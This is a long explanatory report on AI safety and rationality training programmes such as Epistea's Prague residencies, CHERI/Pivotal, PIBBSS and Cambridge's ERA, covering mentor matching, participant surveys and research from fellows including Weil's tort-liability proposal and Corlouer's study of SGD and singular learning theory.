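The biggest attraction was a series of four workshops by the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches techniques for thinking and making decisions. One technique is double crux, in which two people who disagree look for an underlying disagreement on which the first depends. Each would change their mind about the original question if they were wrong about the underlying one. The free workshops each lasted four and a half days and were CFAR's first in nearly three years. The organisers described them as experimental. According to the lecture notes, 137 people took part.

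CFAR held the workshops in a village about 90 minutes from Prague and suggested that participants come early or stay on for the season. Those who did could meet the residents, but anyone who went straight home got little from the season beyond the workshop. The 137 participants are therefore better evidence of demand for CFAR's teaching than for a season in Prague.

The residents worked on subjects including AI safety, animal welfare, forecasting, pandemic preparedness and communications. Some had a project and others were still exploring. This variety made unexpected meetings more likely, but it probably also meant that two people sharing an office often had little to work on together. In her talk, Kotíková said one of the main challenges was keeping the place intellectually stimulating for such a varied and changing group.

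The organisers were also short of time. They decided on the season in May and opened it in September, while setting up the house and relaunching Epistea. Kotíková said that one of the three was always getting too little attention. The team had knowingly accepted this because they thought a more polished start would have meant waiting a year and a half.

She concluded that organisers should have systems for invoices and reimbursements ready before anyone arrives. They should also write down house rules, from cleaning rotas to how people should treat each other, because a temporary international group has no shared habits to rely on. Epistea thought it had been lucky to avoid serious trouble. The residents had wanted more guidance about what the programme expected of them.

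One participant, commenting on Epistea's description of the house, called it by far the best office space they had been to and said they had since become a travelling researcher. They also praised the park, the restaurants and the team's work, but didn't mention any project that had started there. One comment can't show how the other residents felt. The organisers most wanted to increase the number of collaborations, but Epistea's published figures are almost all about attendance and don't include how many collaborations began during the season.

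### The plan for 2023 and what followed

Epistea made the second season narrower and cheaper to run. It mostly limited the subjects to rationality, epistemics and "existential security", its term for protecting humanity from existential risks. It asked people to pay at least part of the cost of using the house and invited outside organisers to bring their own events. The season was to run from 1 September to 10 December.

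The main programme was the ten-week Epistea Residency, from 18 September to 25 November. In May, Epistea was looking for six to ten teams of three to five people. Each member had to work in person at Fixed Point for at least 20 hours a week, so that people could keep part of their usual job. By the end, each team had to present a result, such as a paper or a workshop, or reach a milestone in a longer project.

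Twenty hours a week for ten weeks is 200 hours, compared with about 320 for a CHERI fellow working full-time for eight weeks in Geneva. But a team of four would have at least 800 hours, enough for work that one newcomer could hardly finish in a summer, such as designing, teaching and revising a course.

Epistea's *New wind in rationality’s sails* (2023), the call for applications in July, gave a target of 20 to 30 participants. It listed several directions for projects, and the following examples give an idea of the range:

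- Mechanisms to stop a group from coordinating around a false belief
- Software to help people find the source of a disagreement, which Epistea called an "automated Double-Crux aid"
- Simple, accurate ways to explain the transition to powerful AI to the public
- Tools to help people avoid being taken over by an ideology

Teams could do research, write teaching materials, develop workshops or build software. People without a team could apply alone, and Epistea would suggest others they might join. In exceptional cases someone could take part as an individual.

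Epistea had planned to make its final decisions in early July but moved the application deadline to 24 July and promised answers by the beginning of August. This left successful applicants six or seven weeks to arrange a ten-week stay in Prague, whereas PIBBSS had closed its applications more than four months before its fellows started. Epistea also couldn't yet promise to pay for salaries, travel or accommodation. CFAR had made a preliminary commitment to fund part of the programme, but teams would have to apply to it separately. The part-time requirement probably helped, since someone with a remote job could come without a stipend, but coming would have been much riskier for someone who had to give up a job first.

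Shortly before the season, Epistea wrote that it was preparing to welcome 30 residents, enough for six to ten teams of three to five people, the number of teams planned in May. Epistea doesn't appear to have published how many teams came or what they worked on, so there's no way to tell which of the suggested projects anyone attempted.

The same announcement invited short-term visitors but offered them no money. The season now ended on 15 December. Two readers asked for a calendar of events, one of them after looking for a list on the season's website and not finding one. This gap was awkward for a programme that relied on people coming at the same time, because a visitor with only a week to spend would want to know which week to choose.

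### Was it an AI safety programme?

The 2022 season wasn't strictly an AI safety programme, since AI safety was one of many subjects and nobody had to work on it. The 2023 residency is harder to classify. Epistea compared it to PIBBSS and to SERI-MATS, where newcomers to AI alignment do research with mentors, but focused it on rationality.

Epistea nevertheless argued that this work would help with AI because many potential problems in the transition to powerful AI had to do with how clearly people think, especially in groups. For example, when an AI company decides whether a model is safe to release, its staff have to interpret the results of technical tests, raise their doubts and persuade each other, and they can get this wrong even if the tests are good.

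After its 2019 workshop, Epistea had explained why groups might need methods of their own. People use beliefs both to track what's true and to coordinate. For instance, a team may tell itself that a project is bound to succeed, because this confidence keeps everyone working. A member who insists on giving honest odds makes the team's beliefs more accurate but may also cause the team to break up. Teaching each person to reason better therefore doesn't necessarily make the group work better. Epistea thought this was particularly important for existential risk, because the problems are too large for anyone to solve alone.

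Finally, Epistea believed that work on new methods of reasoning had slowed down and that people interested in rationality had recently turned most of their attention to AI risk. If so, the area was neglected, and one more person working on group reasoning might achieve more than one more person joining a busier field.

Even if bad group decisions could make AI more dangerous, a ten-week residency might not help. A team would have to develop a method that works, and the people who make decisions about AI would have to hear about it, adopt it and keep using it under pressure. The method would also have to change at least some of their decisions. Alignment researchers also often have to persuade an AI company to change something before their work makes a system safer. But they are at least working on the behaviour of AI systems, while a team teaching better habits of discussion may never reach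 anyone who builds or regulates AI.

Readers of the July call argued about whether anyone could measure progress of this kind. One was excited about the residency but worried about a known failing of rationality training, where teachers and students lose track of whether the methods work. This reader wanted participants to show concretely how they had improved, and whether others who did the same training improved too.

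Another reader agreed that this was a real danger but thought that demanding quick, visible results would rule out many valuable things. For example, they had become better at taking a moral stand while people yelled at them, but couldn't attribute the change to any one thing they had done. They also conceded that much of what a strict test ruled out would probably have been worthless.

A third reader argued that good training often works by increasing the rate at which people improve. They imagined someone whose yearly improvement in some hard-to-measure ability rises from 15% to 80%. After two months, this person would be about 10% better than at the start, compared with about 2% without the training. Nobody is likely to notice that difference in something as vague as judgement. After three years at the same rates, though, the person would be almost four times as capable as they would have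 been without the training.

These percentages are illustrative, and nobody offered evidence that any training has such an effect. But if the reader is right, a survey at the end of a residency is close to useless, and Epistea would have to compare participants with similar people several years later. Someone else asked what other signs would show sooner that the training was useful, and got no clear answer.

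Epistea's evidence from 2019 was relatively weak. As participants left its six-day workshop, half rated two games about coordination as extremely useful. Participants also said they would now feel comfortable asking about eight more people for help with questions about rationality. Epistea had deliberately invited people who already had experience of such training, and the organisers acknowledged that the sample was small and planned a follow-up survey. The results suggest that the workshop appealed to people who already liked this sort of training, but they don't show that anyone made better decisions afterwards.

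The measurement problem was more serious for some projects on Epistea's list than for others. A new theory of rationality would be far harder to test than software for resolving disagreements. Researchers could give the software to some pairs of people and not to others, then compare how many pairs in each group found the point they really disagreed about.

The projects also differed in how closely they related to AI safety. Helping the public understand the risks of AI is arguably AI safety work, but developing a general workshop on good habits is not. Without a list of the teams' projects, it's safest to treat the 2023 residency as a rationality programme whose organisers were partly motivated by AI risk.

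### How a residency differs from a fellowship

The two Prague residencies also differed from each other. The 2023 plan added several features of a fellowship, as the table shows. The table uses PIBBSS for comparison because Epistea did.

| | PIBBSS fellowship | Prague residency, 2022 | Epistea Residency, 2023 (plan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the project | In 2022, alignment researchers proposed projects | The resident | The team, within Epistea's subjects |
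| Who advises | Usually a mentor | No mentor promised, but coaching available | Experts in the team's field, with optional coaching |
| What is due | From 2023, regular reports and a final presentation | No stated output | A result or a major milestone |

Residents who choose their own projects work on something they care about and can continue at home, but nobody else has to find the project worthwhile. A PIBBSS fellow normally had at least one researcher who wanted to see the result. PIBBSS let a few fellows work without a mentor in 2023, but the organisers set a fairly high bar for this. Residents in 2022 had no such requirement, so they could spend nine weeks on a question that an expert would have quickly dropped.

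In the 2023 residency, team members could criticise each other's ideas every day, which a mentor who meets them weekly can't do. But people who apply together usually like the same idea already, so they may not be its best critics. Epistea's plan to find an expert for each team would have helped with this lack of criticism.

It's also harder to tell when a residency has failed. A fellowship has clearly failed if most fellows produce nothing useful and then lose interest in the field. But the 2022 residents could leave without a finished project and still have done what Epistea invited them to do, particularly if they had come to decide about their careers. The season as a whole would have failed if people had gone home without starting anything together, or if they would have met and worked together anyway. To find out, Epistea could have asked the residents a year later what they were working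 on, with whom, and how they had met.

The 2023 rules required each team to deliver something by 25 November, so an individual team could fail. But the requirement was loose. A milestone could replace a finished result, and a team developing a workshop could meet the requirement by holding one, even if nobody who attended learned to think more clearly.

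## Where mentors came from and how they were matched

The summer fellowships depended on mentors, although residents in Prague could manage without them. Most mentors had research jobs elsewhere, so organisers had to persuade them to make time for a newcomer. Organisers also had to match fellows and mentors by topic, because an expert in one part of AI safety may know little about another.

### Who proposes the project

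Organisers can accept fellows who propose their own projects and then look for researchers to advise them. This gives newcomers more freedom, but staff may not find a suitable adviser for someone they have already accepted. Organisers can instead start with projects that mentors propose and look for fellows to carry them out. Those fellows are sure of having an adviser, but can choose only among projects that established researchers want done. A few fellows have worked without a mentor, relying on staff and other fellows for advice.

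Applicants to CHERI in 2022 outlined a project or listed some questions, and the team then searched its own network for mentors who suited the students' preferences. Similarly, before Cambridge's programme began, the staff member responsible for each subject looked for a mentor who suited the fellow's project and could help the fellow in the long run. Stanford's staff matched fellows with mentors case by case, and only sometimes based the match on the project a fellow wanted to do.

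In its first year, PIBBSS started with the mentors, alignment researchers who proposed the projects. Nora Ammann and TJ talked to the mentors about the interdisciplinary questions that interested them most. PIBBSS sorted these questions into six research areas, including one on understanding minds and another on how people coordinate in societies and economies.

A project can come from both the mentor and the fellow. One mentor in 2023 had only a general interest in what neuroscience could contribute to interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally. The mentor told PIBBSS that the fellow turned this interest into several possible projects, then chose one of the most promising and carried it out.

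In its first year under a new name, the Swiss fellowship kept its approach. Pivotal (2024) asked applicants for a preliminary proposal, and its research managers then helped successful applicants improve it and find a suitable mentor. Pivotal reversed the order in 2025.

| Programme | Who proposed the project | How participants got a mentor |
|---|---|---|
| CHERI 2022 | Fellow | Staff searched their own network |
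| PIBBSS 2022 | Alignment researcher | Staff looked for a fellow with the right background |
| PIBBSS 2023 | Varied | Staff paired most fellows with a mentor, and a handful had none |
| Prague Fall Season 2022 | Resident | Epistea promised no mentor |
| Epistea Residency 2023 (plan) | Team | Epistea would look for an expert |
| Pivotal 2024 | Fellow | Research managers helped to find one |
| Pivotal from summer 2025 | Mentor | Applicants applied to one or more mentors |

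### Finding mentors in Switzerland

CHERI was still looking for mentors when the Long-Term Future Fund decided on its first grant in 2021. Some advisers had agreed to take part, and Ozzie Gooen used his grant report to invite other suitable readers to get in touch. When a reader asked whether he meant mentors for the students or advisers on running the programme, Gooen replied that he mainly meant mentors, though the organisers could use both. The search probably became harder that summer, when CHERI took in extra students from programmes that had run out of room.

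One participant that year, Manon Gouiran, also found help elsewhere. She had just started her CHERI project when she answered an open call by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a research organisation, for advisees and collaborators. In a testimonial GCRI published, she recalled telling the institute she was fairly set on doing research but hadn't decided on a topic. Seth Baum of GCRI advised her on whether to do a PhD and introduced her to other people when he couldn't answer her questions. He also taught her how to draw conclusions from the existing literature and write a good paper.

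She then worked with Baum's group and Dakota Norris, a master's student in Canada, on whether "moral circle expansion" could improve the management of global catastrophic risks. The term means widening the range of beings whose interests people take into account.

GCRI chose to publish this testimonial and five others, so other advisees may have been less satisfied. Gouiran didn't mention a CHERI mentor, so it's unclear whether GCRI's help added to a mentor's advice or made up for the lack of one. Her case shows that a fellow could find an experienced adviser whom the organisers hadn't found. But she had to notice the call and answer it, and organisers can't expect every student to do that.

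By 2022 CHERI's staff were relying on their own contacts for mentors. They could probably judge these people well, but they might not have known anyone suited to a student with an unusual interest. The Cambridge organisers also recruited openly. CERI's *Mentor Interest Form for the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative Summer Research Fellowship* offered £40 an hour and said that filling it in didn't commit anyone to taking part. The next year CERI, now renamed ERA, offered to send potential mentors a list of fellows with similar research interests. An open form can reach researchers the staff don't know, but someone then has to check whether they would make good mentors.

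For its 2023 fellowship in Geneva, CHERI promised applicants guidance from experienced researchers, but its call for applications didn't name them or explain how it would match them with fellows.

### How many fellows each mentor had

PIBBSS had 20 fellows and 14 mentors in 2022, then 18 fellows and 11 mentors in 2023. The number of fellows per mentor rose from 1.4 to 1.6, which suggests that mentors had more to do.

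The 2023 figure is too high because it includes fellows who had no mentor. According to PIBBSS, most mentors that year had one fellow, some had two, and a handful of fellows worked on their own. If four fellows had no mentor, for example, the 11 mentors had 14 fellows between them, or about 1.3 each, with eight mentors having one fellow and three having two.

Some fellows also worked on joint projects, where a mentor can advise two people in one meeting. By PIBBSS's approximate count, the 20 fellows in 2022 had 18 projects.

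How much help each fellow needs probably matters more than these ratios, since a mentor with two experienced researchers may well have less work than a mentor with one undergraduate. One mentor in 2023 received pages of useful mathematics and philosophy from their fellow every week and gave very little guidance. Another spent most meetings hearing what the fellow had found, encouraging him to continue and suggesting useful contacts. These accounts come from comments that PIBBSS chose to publish, but they fit the greater research experience of its 2023 cohort.

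The organisers let a fellow work without a mentor only if they were excited about the fellow's proposed research and had enough evidence that the fellow could work independently. Afterwards they thought this had essentially worked well and could partly relieve the field's shortage of mentors. But they had picked these fellows because they seemed likely to succeed on their own, so the result is weak evidence of how a typical newcomer would have done without a mentor. A more informative test would be for an outside expert to compare their work with that of equally experienced fellows who had mentors, without knowing who had one.

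PIBBSS has since expanded its support for independent researchers. In its review of the 2022 fellowship, it suggested a longer programme for people who could already pursue their own research, and in January 2024 it launched an affiliate programme to support sustained work. Its 2024 summer fellowship still paired researchers with mentors from AI alignment.

### What fellows thought of their mentors

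In 2022 the organisers at CHERI, Stanford and Cambridge ran a joint survey of their fellows that included questions about mentors. Fellows generally found their mentors useful, but their ratings from 1 to 10 fell into two clusters, possibly because some matches worked well and others didn't.

Fellows may also have understood the scale differently. The organisers had labelled the lowest score "not very useful", which the survey's author later called a mistake. One fellow who had received a little help might give a 1 because the label described the mentor accurately, while another who had received the same help might assume that 1 meant completely useless and give a 4. If enough fellows disagreed in this way, the ratings could form two clusters even without two distinct groups of mentors.

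The fellows also rated how friendly and pleasant their mentors were, on a scale with clearer labels. Almost everyone gave a good rating, so if some of the matches were poor, the usual reason was probably a lack of time or relevant knowledge.

CHERI's average was slightly lower than the other programmes' on both questions, and its fellows' ratings varied a lot. CHERI had only 21 fellows, so a couple of unhappy ones could account for much of the gap. If 15 people answered and two gave a 3 instead of a 9, the average would fall by 0.8 points. A real difference could have several causes. CHERI's fellows worked remotely for most of the summer, some were new to the field, and its staff may have had fewer potential mentors to choose from.

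Halfway through the summer, fellows also divided the credit for their project idea among themselves, their mentor and other people. A fellow who answered 30:60:10, for example, gave the mentor most of the credit. Essentially every Stanford fellow claimed less than half of the credit, while most Cambridge fellows claimed more than half. A clear minority across the programmes gave most of the credit to someone other than themselves or their mentor. The survey's author described no particular tendency among the Swiss fellows.

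The gap between Stanford and Cambridge fits how they matched fellows with mentors, since Cambridge started with the fellow's project and Stanford only sometimes did. Fellows may well overestimate their own contribution, and their mentors might have divided the credit differently. But fellows at both universities would be prone to this, so it doesn't easily explain why their answers were so far apart.

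### What mentors thought

Mentoring takes time that an experienced researcher could spend on their own work, so a fellowship could slow down research even if the fellows benefit. PIBBSS asked its 2022 mentors how taking part compared with other uses of their time. Of the ten who answered, six said it was strictly better and two said it was equally good.

Four of the 14 mentors didn't answer. If all four thought the fellowship was a worse use of their time, the share who considered it at least as good would fall from 80% to 57%. If all four considered it at least as good, the share would rise to 86%. The true share is probably below 80%, because mentors who had lost interest in the programme were less likely to fill in the form, though some of the four may have been busy.

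The survey also left out everyone who had declined to mentor, including people who expected to gain little from it. So it's better evidence about the mentors PIBBSS already had than about those it would need to recruit to expand.

The mentors who answered said they mainly benefited from developing their own ideas with the fellow, meeting possible collaborators and making progress on a joint project. The organisers counted three to five long-term collaborations among fellows and mentors. But mentors were noticeably less enthusiastic about projects that used other disciplines to study the foundations of aligning modern machine learning systems. These projects were also the hardest for fellows who knew little about machine learning.

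PIBBSS reported, without giving numbers, that its 2023 mentors thought the programme was a good use of their time and felt strongly that it should continue. One mentor enjoyed having two smart people to discuss ideas with because almost nobody else at their university worked on alignment. Researchers in this position may be easier to recruit as mentors than those with many colleagues in the field, since mentoring gives them company as well as help with their research.

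### Are mentors the scarce resource?

After its first fellowship, PIBBSS wrote that mentors were scarce in the field and considered running part of the programme with less help from them. The argument is that many people want to enter AI safety, few researchers have enough experience to guide them, and each can advise only one or two at a time. If so, organisers can't offer many more places just by raising more money.

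There is no shortage of applicants. Pivotal (2026) says it typically accepts around 3% of them and that each fellow has about 25 peers, which would imply more than 800 applicants for a cohort of that size. But the number of places could also depend on desks, stipends and staff. In the same announcement, Pivotal was looking for more research managers. It also offered $1,000 to anyone who recommended a successful applicant, ten times what it offered in 2024, which suggests that very strong applicants are hard to find too.

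In 2020, the Future of Humanity Institute's organisers had spare mentors, but not for the subjects their fellows wanted to work on. Organisers can therefore be short of suitable mentors even when plenty of researchers are willing to mentor.

Paying mentors is cheap compared with paying fellows. At Cambridge's rate of £40 an hour, ten weekly one-hour meetings cost £400, while the fellow's stipend was £5,600. Doubling the length of these meetings would cost another £400 per fellow, but a researcher with a full-time job may not have another hour a week to spare at any reasonable price.

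Remote mentoring gives organisers more mentors to choose from, since a mentor can live anywhere. ERA's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes fellows who work together in a Cambridge office and may speak to their mentor in a call. Remote mentors save travel time but still have to read drafts and attend meetings. They also miss the benefits of visiting. One PIBBSS mentor who spent a week in Prague in 2023 counted the visit among the main benefits of taking part and would have liked to stay longer.

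Research managers can take over some of a mentor's work. At Pivotal, they meet each fellow weekly to help with the project's scope, practical obstacles and career plans. PIBBSS introduced project reports in 2023 for a similar purpose. At the start, middle and end of the programme, fellows set out their goals and progress, explained how the research was supposed to help, and did a "pre-mortem", imagining that the project had failed and working out why. Fellows who have done this can use their mentor's time for the research itself. But a research manager who isn't an expert in the subject may not notice that someone has already solved the problem or that a proof contains a mistake. At Pivotal, every fellow still meets a mentor weekly.

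Fellows can also help each other. One PIBBSS fellow in 2023 reported serious research collaborations with five people they wouldn't otherwise have worked with. Peers have more time than mentors and may find it easier to admit confusion to each other, though newcomers can also share the same misunderstanding. Organisers can combine both kinds of help by assigning a mentor to a team. Cambridge AI Safety Hub's *MARS 3.0 Mentor Application* (2025) invited researchers to guide a small team on a project of the mentor's choice. A mentor can meet a team of four once a week instead of holding four separate meetings. In the 2022 joint survey, none of the few fellows who had worked in a team thought they would have been more productive alone.

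How many people can mentor depends on how much experience organisers require. SPAR, which also offers mentored projects in AI safety, lets senior graduate students, postdocs, academics and technical staff at AI companies propose a project on any AI safety topic. Junior graduate students can also mentor, but only on topics close to their own research. SPAR's mentors typically spend 2 to 10 hours a week on a project, compared with one short weekly meeting for most mentors at the Future of Humanity Institute. A less experienced researcher with more time to spare may teach a beginner more than a leading expert would.

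Expert mentors are hardest to replace when a fellow needs to know whether a question is worth asking or an answer is right. An organiser with too few of them could reserve their time for those judgements and rely on staff, peers and junior researchers for other help.

### Pivotal starts with the mentors

The older approach could work well. Pivotal (2024) quoted a fellow from that summer who had developed an idea and submitted a paper with a leading expert as mentor. But under this approach, research managers had to look for a mentor after they had accepted the fellow.

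Häberli and Tilman (March 2025) announced in *Applications Open* that Pivotal would present the mentors first and applicants would apply to one or more of them. Pivotal wanted mentors with research experience who were working on important open questions in areas where fellows could make a meaningful contribution. The last condition rules out some excellent researchers, since a newcomer can't contribute much in nine weeks to work that requires years of training.

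The organisers expected projects to have a clear scope from the start, because the mentors had already thought about which contributions would be most valuable. Applicants could still ask staff to match them with a mentor, but Pivotal (2025) said this was no longer its main focus and recommended that they also apply to ERA.

Pivotal doesn't appear to have explained how it finds these mentors. The Cambridge AI Safety Hub recruited mentors through a public form and reviewed applications as they arrived. Pivotal may rely more on personal contacts, which would be easier now than in 2021, when it had no previous mentors to ask. tobias h's LessWrong announcements list Google DeepMind, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio among the mentors' employers. The mentors for Pivotal's separate biodefense fellowship in August 2026 also included someone from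 Coefficient Giving, which funded the Swiss fellowship in 2023 under its former name, Open Philanthropy.

Starting with the mentors also made part of the application specific to each mentor. In 2026 the main form took most people less than an hour, and each mentor's additional section took 15 to 30 minutes. Shortlisted applicants recorded or attended a short video interview, did a task for the specific mentor and had a personal interview. One mentor offering two interpretability projects expected most applicants to have spent more than 40 hours on related work, but he encouraged researchers from other fields, such as neuroscience, to apply with less experience.

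Mentors know what their projects involve, so they can set requirements like these and may choose more suitable fellows than general staff would. The arrangement also helps applicants who want to do research but don't have a question yet. Pivotal's *9+ weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* (2025) suggests that reading the mentors' profiles can help people clarify their interests.

The new system is less helpful for someone with a good idea that no mentor is working on. In 2022, CHERI could accept that person and then look for an adviser. Now the applicant has to persuade a mentor to take on the idea, ask the staff for a match, or apply with a different project.

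## What research the programmes produced

A fellow and a mentor can have a productive summer without making any of their work public. This makes the research harder for outsiders to judge than the design of the programmes, because organisers may know of good work that outsiders can't see.

Research output here means anything a project produced that other people can read, watch or use. Readers can usually check the most in a finished paper, because it sets out the full method, and reviewers may have criticised it before publication. A forum post can appear within days, and readers can reply to it. A talk can present the main ideas early but rarely has time for every proof or experimental detail. Organisers also report progress that exists only in private documents and conversations. This progress may be real, but outsiders cannot check it.

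### Too little to read in 2022

After the first PIBBSS fellowship, the organisers judged that at least 6 to 10 of the 20 fellows had made interesting progress on promising research. They gave three examples: a project on how brains shape their own rewards, one on whether future AI systems could corrupt or manipulate people's minds, and one that used the mathematics of changing systems to describe goal-directed behaviour.

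The organisers didn't publish the criteria behind this count. They had reasons to inflate it, since they had chosen the fellows and were applying for money to run the programme again. But the count may leave out half the cohort or more, so they don't appear to have exaggerated.

About nine of the 18 projects studied the foundations of intelligent systems, such as what makes something an agent. The organisers thought roughly half of these projects had gained momentum, and they expected any benefit for AI safety to be mostly indirect. For example, a better theory of agents might help researchers predict how an AI system will behave, but somebody would still have to turn that into a safety method.

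They wrote that too little of the progress had become work other people could read by the end of the summer, and that this was perhaps the most important thing to improve.

They suspected that academic incentives were part of the cause. A neuroscientist looking for a university job gains more from a journal article than from a forum post, but an article takes much longer to write. A fellow who aims for an article may have nothing finished by September, and other researchers can't point out mistakes in time for the fellow to fix them.

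When a reader asked why the review didn't link to any research, the organisers gave several more reasons. Some fellows had submitted manuscripts to academic venues, and others wanted to develop their projects further before publishing. A few had to consider whether their results might be dangerous to share. Some projects were mainly meant to inform the mentor's own research and might never lead to a publication. One of the two teams working on goal-directed behaviour had posted updates on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research.

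The organisers left these decisions to the fellows and their mentors. They also offered to discuss a more detailed evaluation with people who assess projects, with some restrictions on sharing it. Each reason for waiting is sensible, but outsiders can't distinguish a project held back because it's promising from one that has failed.

### Reports and a symposium in 2023

The following year PIBBSS had fellows write three project reports during the summer, so a fellow would have a document by September even if a journal article was still a year away. PIBBSS ended the fellowship with a public symposium, where fellows presented their projects to about 170 visitors. The organisers believed the reports had increased both the amount and the quality of readable work, and they were much more excited about the research than in 2022.

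Some of this increase was automatic, because requiring reports produces more written work even if the research is no better. The number of visitors shows that people were interested, though some may have come for a single talk. But the change did deal with the problem the organisers had identified, because people outside the programme could now hear about a project and criticise it while the fellow was still working on it.

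The organisers also published a list describing each of the 18 fellows' projects. They marked only one paper, Gabriel Weil's, as published, and only one fellow, Erin Cooper, as having submitted no written work. They wrote the list a few months after the fellowship, so it leaves out anything that appeared later.

Roughly eight of the fellows worked on theories of agency, thought or decision-making. At least five studied language models, often using ideas from their own disciplines. Matthew Lutz, who had studied the collective behaviour of army ants, looked for abilities that might emerge in a group of language models but not in a single, more powerful one. Sambita Modak repeatedly fed text through a language model and studied how the text's traits evolved. Nischal Mainali applied geometric methods from neuroscience to language models. Sammy Martin worked on policy and wrote about the misuse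 of very powerful AI, including in war.

The projects by Weil, Guillaume Corlouer, Ninell Oldenburg and Martín Soto have enough public material to examine in detail. Projects with that much material are probably more successful than average, so these show what a fellow could achieve in a summer rather than what one typically did.

### Making AI developers pay for risk

Weil, an American law professor, asked whether the threat of lawsuits could make AI developers more careful about catastrophes. Tort law lets people sue whoever harmed them, so a company that expects to pay for the harm it does has a reason to spend money preventing it.

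In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argued that the incentive liability creates fails for the worst disasters. A company can't pay for damage far greater than its assets, and if an AI system caused human extinction, nobody would be left to sue. Yet he thought most of the expected harm from AI came from catastrophic scenarios.

He used legal analysis to find where existing American law would fail, and proposed changes. His own summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, identifies two main gaps: the law requires proof of negligence, and it severely limits punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's compensation.

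Negligence means failing to take reasonable care. This is hard to prove when nobody knows how to make a powerful AI system safe, because a developer may take every recognised precaution and still cause a disaster. Weil proposed strict liability instead, which makes the developer pay however careful it was. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger, for which American law already imposes strict liability because both are uncommon and remain dangerous even when people take care.

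Strict liability doesn't help with disasters too large for anyone to pay for, so Weil also proposed a new kind of punitive damages. Suppose an AI system has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a $100 million accident, which its developer can afford, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, which the developer can't. The expected cost is $1 million for the accident and $100 million for the disaster. But if courts award only compensation, the developer has little financial reason to think about the disaster.

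Under Weil's proposal, a court could make the developer pay for the risk of the disaster when the smaller accident happens. The accident has only a 1 in 100 chance, so the court would have to add $10 billion in punitive damages for the developer to expect to pay the missing $100 million. The developer would then have a reason to reduce the risk of disaster before one occurred.

The size of the award depends on an estimate that no court can check, and two honest experts could easily disagree about it by a factor of ten. If the real chance of disaster is 1 in 100,000, the punitive damages should be $1 billion instead of $10 billion.

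A developer might also respond by preventing the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without making a catastrophe less likely. It would face fewer lawsuits, and the public would lose the warnings those accidents provide. Weil agreed in a forum discussion that this was a real danger. His framework would apply punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective ways of preventing the accident would also tend to reduce the uninsurable risk. This helps, but a court would have to decide which safety measures work against a disaster that has never happened.

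Weil was highly confident in his description of current law but called his recommendations much more controversial. He said most objections came from people who doubted that AI posed a catastrophic risk or that his proposals were politically viable.

Since the fellowship, Weil has discussed the project at length in an interview on the AXRP podcast, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024). Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued in the online publication Lawfare that tort law should mostly fill gaps until governments introduce proper regulation. Weil replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability deals directly with the main policy problem of advanced AI.

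He was still working on the framework in February 2026, when he was due to present it at Harvard. By then it also included insurance requirements that would increase with a model's dangerous capabilities. Harvard College (2026) noted that he regularly consulted with legislators, which gives his ideas a route into law but doesn't guarantee that legislators will adopt them.

### How training settles on a solution

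Corlouer studied stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard way to train neural networks. In SGD, a computer measures a model's error, or loss, on a small random batch of examples, changes the model's parameters slightly to reduce the loss, then repeats this with another batch. Many parameter settings can have the same low loss, and Corlouer wanted to know which of them SGD tends to reach.

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory describes which minima of the loss Bayesian statistics favours. Bayesian statistics spreads probability over all parameter settings and shifts it towards those that fit the data. If several minima have the same loss, the probability eventually concentrates on the one with the broadest, flattest surroundings. Flat minima are called degenerate in this theory.

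For a model with a single parameter, w, the loss near a minimum at w = 0 might rise like w² or like w⁴. The settings whose loss is within 0.0001 of its lowest value cover an interval 0.02 wide for w² and 0.2 wide for w⁴. As this margin shrinks, the width shrinks in proportion to the margin raised to a power. That power is the learning coefficient, which is 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴. A lower coefficient means a more degenerate minimum.

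The learning coefficient determines how much more probability one minimum gets than another in Bayesian statistics. Ignoring constant factors, the w⁴ minimum gets about ten times as much probability as the w² minimum with 10,000 examples, and about 100 times as much with 100 million. *Math for AI safety*, a survey for mathematicians, gives the general rule that the learning coefficient replaces half the number of parameters in the Bayesian penalty for complexity.

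If SGD settled on the solutions that Bayesian inference predicts, researchers could use the geometry of the loss to help predict what a network will learn. In *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*, Corlouer (2024) tested whether it does, using models with one or two parameters. He generated artificial data, ran SGD from many random starting points and compared the endpoints with the Bayesian prediction.

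In two of the four main tests, SGD behaved roughly as the theory predicts:

- In a one-parameter model with a sharp minimum and a degenerate one, almost all runs left the sharp minimum if the steps were large enough. An unusual batch could push the parameter far from the minimum, and the next step could carry it over the barrier.
- In a two-parameter model, the runs started in a valley where every point had the lowest possible loss. They zigzagged towards the most degenerate point, slowing down as they approached it.

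SGD got stuck in the other two tests. When both minima of a one-parameter model were degenerate, no run escaped the less degenerate one during the simulation. When the valley was degenerate in both directions, runs stayed at the point where they reached it, even though no barrier separated them from the most degenerate point.

Corlouer explained this by showing that the noise in SGD fades in flat directions. Suppose a model with one parameter w predicts h(w)x from an input x, and the right answer is zero plus a random error e. The gradient from one example is h′(w) × x × (h(w)x − e), where h′ is the slope of h. At the minimum, h(w) is zero, which leaves −h′(w)xe. If the slope isn't zero, the random errors keep moving the parameter. At a degenerate minimum the slope is also zero, so every example gives a gradient of exactly zero and the parameter stops moving.

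Bayesian statistics compares all the settings at once, so it avoids the difficulty SGD has in moving from one to another. The project therefore gave clear examples in which the Bayesian theory doesn't predict what SGD will do.

How far this applies to real networks is uncertain. They can have billions of parameters, and Corlouer noted that developers usually stop training large language models before the models settle at a minimum. In his algebra, he also assumed a model that is linear in its input, which neural networks generally aren't. He thought it plausible that the result would generalise, partly because other researchers had found a similar relationship between noise and flatness under different assumptions.

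Others have continued to work on the question. In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2026) modelled the late stages of SGD as diffusion through a porous material and found a close relationship to Bayesian statistics under reasonable training settings. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) analyses training with small steps, but not for networks with certain common components. *Math for AI safety* (2026) still lists the relationship between singular learning theory and SGD as a central open question. Specialists therefore care about the topic Corlouer picked, though this alone doesn't show that they built on his experiments.

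### Agents that learn social norms

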